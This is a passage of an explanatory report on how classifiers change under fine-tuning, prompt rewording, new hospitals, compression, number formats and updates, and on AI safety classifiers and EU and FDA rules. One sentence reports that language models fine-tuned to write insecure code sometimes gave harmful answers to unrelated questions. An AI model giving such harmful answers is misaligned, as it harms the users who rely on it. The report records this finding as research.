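Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. The last layer is a single new weight, *v*, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, *x*₂ is always 0.

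If the builder trains only *v*, it rises to 1 and the network is right on every input. If the builder trains all three weights, *v* and *b*₁ grow together until their product is 1. But *b*₂ stays at 1, because an input that is always 0 produces no gradient. With very small training steps, *v* ends at about 0.79 and *b*₁ at about 1.27, so the network computes

*x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂

This fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but is wrong whenever *x*₂ is not 0. Fine-tuning changes the feature in the direction that the data cover and leaves it unchanged in the other, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. Training the last layer first avoids this, because once *v* is 1, the error is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the other weights.

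Real networks behaved as this account predicts. Fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, and training the last layer first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller. Fine-tuning all the layers can still work better if the pretrained features are poor or the new data closely resemble the old.

### Averaging the weights

CLIP's captions already give it a working last layer, but fine-tuning all its layers still reduces robustness. Wortsman and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

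θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for the share given to the fine-tuned model. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
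| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average of the first and third versions | 86.8% | 76.9% |

On both kinds of data, the averaged model was more accurate than either of the two models it combines. It takes no more computation to run than a single model. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the same loss from ordinary fine-tuning in a smaller CLIP model. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.4% to 75.9%, while average accuracy on shifted data fell from 48.7% to 44.2%.

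Averaging works here because the original and fine-tuned weights apparently lie in the same low-loss region. The two models also have different strengths. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the original model was more confident on most shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more reliable.

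Averaging also makes the choice of settings less risky. In one comparison, models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on ImageNet, but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A builder looking only at the ImageNet score could not have known which to choose. With averaging, the builder can try different values of α without retraining, and α = 0.5 was close to the best value in most of the experiments.

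The method has been tested mainly on image classifiers. It needs an original model that can already attempt the task, though not necessarily well. On the satellite and wildlife images, averaging improved results on shifted data by 3.5 and 6.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Can pretraining go on too long?

Language models can become harder to fine-tune as pretraining continues. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied saved versions of the billion-weight OLMo model. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It performed about as well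 as a version pretrained on half as much text.

They explain this with two opposing effects. Longer pretraining lowers the model's loss but makes the model more sensitive to changes in its weights. If *L* is the loss before fine-tuning, *h* the curvature of the loss and *r* the distance that the weights move, the loss on the original kind of text afterwards is roughly

*L* + ½*hr*²

Suppose longer pretraining lowers *L* from 3.0 to 2.9 but raises *h* from 2 to 4. The longer-trained model is still better if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.2 (2.98 against 3.04), but worse if it moves them by 0.4 (3.22 against 3.16).

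Springer and colleagues found this pattern in small models that they trained from scratch. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. In their tests of existing models, however, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. It is unclear when, or whether, larger models begin to decline.

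The learning rate may be part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point out that developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining. In plain gradient descent, smaller steps let a network settle in a sharper valley of the loss, where later changes to the weights do more harm. This may not hold exactly for language models, whose training methods are more complicated.

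Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at different learning rates. Among versions that fitted the new data equally well, those trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests changes to pretraining instead. In models with 60 million weights, a higher peak learning rate or an optimiser that favours flatter valleys made the loss less sensitive to fine-tuning.

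These experiments mostly measure lost general ability, not a classifier's accuracy under shift, but they give developers the same reason to test models on more than the fine-tuning task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect of fine-tuning: language models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### Classifying with a prompt

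A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the review, and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. The wording of the prompt is then part of the classifier, so changing it can change the predicted labels.

Suppose a new wording makes the model slightly more likely to answer "positive", adding 0.5 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative"). A review that the model gave a 38% probability of being positive now gets about 50%. Every review that started between those two figures switches from negative to positive, although the reviews themselves haven't changed. Clear cases keep their labels, so a small shift matters most for datasets with many borderline cases.

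Effects in practice can be much larger. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt included a few examples, changing only its formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could alter LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. That model is now old, and its worst case is a poor guide to current ones. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that benchmarks for models that handle both images and text rarely vary the prompts systematically, so it is hard to tell how much ordinary rephrasing affects these models.

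The wording of captions and category names can also substantially change CLIP's accuracy, as Fang and colleagues found in more than a hundred experiments, including some with captions padded with random words. Some wordings appeared to raise effective robustness, but only because they made CLIP less accurate overall. A classifier that guesses at random on half of all images also loses less accuracy when conditions change, because its accuracy is lower to begin with. On ObjectNet, using the dataset's own category names instead of ImageNet's raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points, according to Wortsman and colleagues.

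Developers can measure sensitivity to prompt wording the same way they measure sensitivity to the random seed, which also persists in large pretrained models. They write several prompts that a person would consider equivalent, run each on the same cases, and report the spread in accuracy and the disagreement rate. CLIP users often average the lists of numbers the model produces for several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a picture of a lemon". This improves accuracy and makes the result depend less on any one wording.

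## What does this sensitivity mean for classifiers in use?

A classifier usually does somewhat worse at a new site than in its developers' tests, and nobody can reliably predict how much worse without testing it there. Medicine has the most evidence. In one review of medical imaging systems, about four in five performed worse at outside hospitals, and about a quarter performed much worse. A classifier can also change after testing when engineers compress it, update it or run it on different hardware.

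### Results at outside hospitals

External validation means testing an algorithm on data from another institution. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that tested 86 algorithms this way. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on the outside data. About half would have done so by chance if the change of institution made no difference. The loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 70 and at least 0.10 for 21, on measures such as AUC that run from 0 to 1. None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the loss. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) found an average loss of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

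Newer systems show a similar pattern. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median AUC loss of about 0.03 in studies from 2022 to mid-2025. This figure is rough because only six studies met the inclusion criteria and the summary table has a mislabelled row.

A small loss in AUC can accompany a large change in how a classifier performs in practice. AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks patients, but a hospital needs a yes or no, which comes from comparing each patient's score with a threshold. The detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition who get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people without the condition who get a yes.

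In one of the six studies, a network was used to detect fractures in CT scans of the neck. Its detection rate was 85% on data similar to its training data and 86% on scans of older trauma patients, but its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 30%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a fracture, that would mean 285 false alarms instead of 57.

Sometimes only the threshold is wrong. Suppose the scores of healthy and sick patients follow bell curves centered on 0 and 2.6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.56 gives a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If a new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 14%. The hospital can fix this by resetting the threshold using its own patients' scores. The fracture network had more than a threshold problem, since a uniform rise in scores would have clearly raised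 its detection rate too.

Three meta-analyses from 2026, each pooling many studies, compare detection rates on data similar to the training data and on outside data. *Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph node metastasis* covers undetected spread of lung cancer. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covers the disappearance of tumours after treatment, and *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* covers a mutation in brain tumours.

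| Condition to detect | Detection rate, familiar data | Detection rate, outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed spread of lung cancer | 85% | 72% |
| Disappearance of oesophageal cancer | 77% | 73% |
| Mutation in brain tumours | 86% | 83% |

Only the lung cancer gap is large compared with its margin of error. The two columns come from partly different studies, and some of the models use simpler methods than deep learning. In the oesophageal studies, AUC rose slightly on familiar data between 2019 and 2026 but fell on outside data.

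Models that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data, as they did in the underspecification experiments. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) compared eight deep learning models. Their AUCs ranged from 0.941 to 0.962 on familiar data and from 0.626 to 0.845 at one outside hospital. Five radiologists also did much worse on the outside images. Their average AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.751 at one hospital and 0.670 at the other. The outside cases were therefore probably harder for everyone, which explains much of the average fall but not the gap between models.

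Some classifiers perform about as well on outside data as on familiar data. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, a network that reads fetal heart recordings had an AUC of 0.880 on familiar data and between 0.862 and 0.895 on three outside test sets. In *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model*, the AUC of a network that judges throat images fell from 0.89 to 0.85 on Greek patients and to 0.88 on Spanish patients, but neither drop was statistically significant.

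Results can differ this much even for a single disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India, and a speech classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on unfamiliar groups of speakers. A handwriting classifier fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language its developers had left out of training. Guessing would give 50%.

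Most published systems have not had an outside test. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) found outside tests in 11 of 40 studies, and only one study followed new patients forward in time. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found them in 18.8% of studies. That review suggests that teams with stronger models may be more likely to seek an outside test. If so, the published performance losses understate what a typical model would lose.

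### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tried out a deep learning system there. Nurses had been sending photographs of patients' eyes to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. The system could in principle answer within ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

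For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what busy clinics could produce. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article on the study, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and at one clinic a slow connection limited the nurses to ten patients in the first two hours.

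None of this would lower an accuracy score computed on good photographs. Rejecting poor images, like letting an ensemble decline to answer, makes the remaining answers more reliable, but someone has to deal with the rejected cases. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that after the fieldwork, the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere.

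The system did well in later studies. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) followed new patients in Thailand's national screening programme and found that the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same cases.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They drew photographs at random from 45 sites and asked American eye doctors to grade them. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases, with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but it also refers moderate cases, so every patient in the sample with severe disease got a referral.

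The system missed no referrals among the sample's 146 severe cases, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Most of the researchers worked for Google. They kept only images on which all three graders reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest. The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs for poor image quality, while the doctors found only 13.1% impossible to grade. It rejected about a third of the photographs of people over 60.

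One system's success is weak evidence that its competitors will work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several systems on Indian patients. Detection rates ranged from 60% to 98%, and false-alarm rates from 4% to 86%. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) examined a system whose developers had used images from table-top hospital cameras, taken after drops had widened the patients' pupils. Field workers in India used it house to house, with handheld cameras and no drops. It put only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral in the right category, and only 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed one.

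### Smaller networks, newer versions

Engineers compress networks to make them faster or to fit them on a phone. They can prune a network, which sets its least important weights to zero, or quantise it, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues trained groups of image networks with and without compression. They compared each group's most common answer for each image, so that differences between individual training runs would largely cancel out. Compression barely changed overall accuracy, but it changed the most common answer on a small set of images, many of them unusual or hard for people to label. It did the most harm to rare kinds of example.

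Such harm can also fall on particular groups of people. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) cites work by Tran and colleagues that links the unequal effects of pruning partly to how far each group's cases lie from the decision boundary. A small change in score is enough to change the answer for a case near the boundary. The paper also cites a study of quantised language models that found slightly more stereotyping and unfairness, mostly under aggressive compression.

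An update can do harm even if it makes a classifier more accurate. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The change in accuracy is

new accuracy − old accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

If an update raises a classifier's accuracy by two percentage points, it could have fixed 2% of cases and broken none, or fixed 7% and broken 5%. The accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case the classifier is now wrong on cases where people had been able to rely on it. Other software may also depend on the old answers.

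Ordinary retraining can introduce many new errors, even when accuracy stays the same. CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds disagree on about a tenth of images. If one replaced another, up to about 5% of all images could go from correctly classified to misclassified, while as many went the other way.

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new model both to predict the labels and to imitate the old model. They give the imitation extra weight on examples the old model got right, because imitating it equally everywhere would also preserve its mistakes. They found that using an ensemble as the old model reduced negative flips further without lowering the new model's accuracy.

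### Same weights, different arithmetic

A classifier can give different answers even when its weights stay the same. Computers round numbers in different ways, and the default depends on the chip and the software. Zhang and Chu tested how much rounding affects decisions about people. They used two language models and three simpler kinds of model to predict income, employment, mortgage approval and readmission to hospital. The models gave each case a score, and a fixed threshold turned the score into a decision.

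If *s* is the exact score, *t* the threshold and δ the rounding error, a decision can change only if

|*s* − *t*| ≤ |δ|

Rounding therefore affects only cases that were already close to the threshold, and coarser rounding affects cases further from it. The table compares results for the smaller language model, which has 4 billion weights, with those from very precise 64-bit arithmetic.

| Arithmetic | Decisions changed, out of 204,204 |
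|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 0 |
| TF32, which keeps about three digits of the numbers it multiplies | 41 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | 586 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format, in software for serving models to users | 3,654 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the arithmetic. In the other rows, different software also does part of the calculation, and FP8 rounds the weights as well.

TF32 affects few people, but which ones depends on the machine. One graphics processor changed 41 decisions and another changed 39, but only about 22 decisions changed on both. Rounding can also push scores in one direction. Apple's M5 processor, in its default mode for one software library, cuts off digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. In a small network that predicted employment, this changed 31 decisions, all from "no" to "yes", and 27 of them concerned men. Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration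 of the mechanism, not as evidence of unfair treatment.

They also ran fairness audits, checking, for example, whether the shares of men and women selected differed by more than 5 percentage points. Changing the arithmetic alone altered none of the 312 verdicts under the tests they had chosen in advance. One verdict changed, but only when they weighted the records to represent the population, because a gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one processor and 5.03 on another.

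The reduced-precision formats changed a few more pass-or-fail results. With FP8, the larger language model labelled 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed a test it had previously failed. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions labelled the same number of people as employed, the gap under FP8 was 5.4 points and the model failed again. FP8 had mainly changed how many people the model labelled as employed, rather than how fairly it ranked them. At the thresholds fixed in advance, every result that changed had already been uncertain because of the limited sample.

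These effects are far smaller than those of rounding during training, probably because a trained classifier processes each case once, with no further updates to amplify the difference.

### Classifiers that screen requests to AI systems

AI companies use learned classifiers to check what people ask their chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Public evidence on these classifiers comes mostly from the companies themselves and is more limited than the evidence on classifiers used in medicine.

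In the paper introducing Llama Guard, a screening model released in 2023, Meta tested the model on unfamiliar data. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 only if the model ranks every harmful message above every harmless one. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, 0.847 on a public set from OpenAI, and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot. Part of this fall comes from differences in what each collection counts as harmful. Few of ToxicChat's messages are toxic, which also lowers the score on this measure. A company that installed the model would face the same two difficulties with its own users' messages.

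*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how OpenAI addressed the mismatch between training data and real traffic by drawing training examples for its moderation classifier from that traffic. Harmful messages are rare there, so OpenAI selected messages that were likely to be informative for training and had people label them.

Anthropic has published false-alarm figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples written to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content. In 2025 it reported that they raised the share of refused requests in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. That is a difference of about 19 refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, too small to rule out chance. In 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a later version.

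Even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 500 harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged requests are harmful. If a new group of users writes in a way that raises the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the share for that group drops to about 2%. If the group is small, an average over all traffic would hardly show this.

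### What a careful deployer can do

Nearly all of this evidence supports testing a classifier on local data before using it. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients and scanning procedures, even when a tool has the CE mark required for sale in Europe. The test should include the poor-quality photographs and unusual cases that staff see, and testers should count how often the system gives no answer.

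Such a test needs more cases than many hospitals expect. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

people who have the condition. In the Indian eye study, 3.7% of gradable photographs showed severe disease. At that rate a random sample would need about 3,700 patients. A hospital can save effort by deliberately adding known positive cases, but it then has to estimate the false-alarm rate separately.

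The same number applies to each group for which the hospital wants a separate detection rate. For small groups, the hospital may have to combine data with other hospitals or accept and report a wide margin of error. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, recommends reporting results for each site instead of only a pooled average. Separate figures for known groups can still miss problems, because the subsets on which models that are better overall do worse may not match any obvious label.

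An organisation that trains or fine-tunes its own classifier can repeat the training with several random seeds and compare the resulting models on stress tests that reflect local conditions. If the models disagree about many cases, it can combine the models or send the disputed cases to a person. A buyer usually receives one finished model, but can ask the supplier how much results varied between training runs and on which kinds of data.

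Monitoring has to continue after launch, because cameras, patients and habits change. Even without knowing the correct labels, a hospital can track how often the system rejects an image and what share of patients it flags. Similar tracking would have revealed the effect of the move to FP8 in Zhang and Chu's experiment at once, since the share of people selected rose by almost ten percentage points. A stable share doesn't prove that the system is flagging the right patients, so someone also has to check a random sample of cases.

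In the Indian study, the team drew about 400 images each quarter, of which about 3.7%, or roughly 15, would be severe cases. If the detection rate fell to 90%, there would still be about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of detecting all 15. A sample of this size would reveal a collapse in the detection rate quickly, but a gradual decline only after several quarters.

After every change, including compression or a software upgrade, the deployer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and list those where the outputs differ. Suppose an update fixes 60 cases and breaks 40. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 100 cases would be like a coin toss, and the number fixed would average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Sixty is two standard deviations above that average, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. The 40 broken cases are still worth checking, in case they belong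 mostly to one group.

Zhang and Chu propose a similar routine for audits. The auditor lists in advance every combination of hardware, software and number format that the classifier may run on, scores the same records twice under each, and reports the full range of results alongside the usual sampling error. Their own documentation fell short of this standard because it omitted some software versions. Customers of a hosted service often can't get that information.

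### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, include protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention random seeds or disagreement between training runs, so a provider could comply without measuring how much a system's predictions change when it is retrained with a different seed.

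The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new review for each significant retraining. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve specified future changes together with the original device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued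 it in August 2025. The recommendations are not legally binding.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and what results each version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover needs a new submission.
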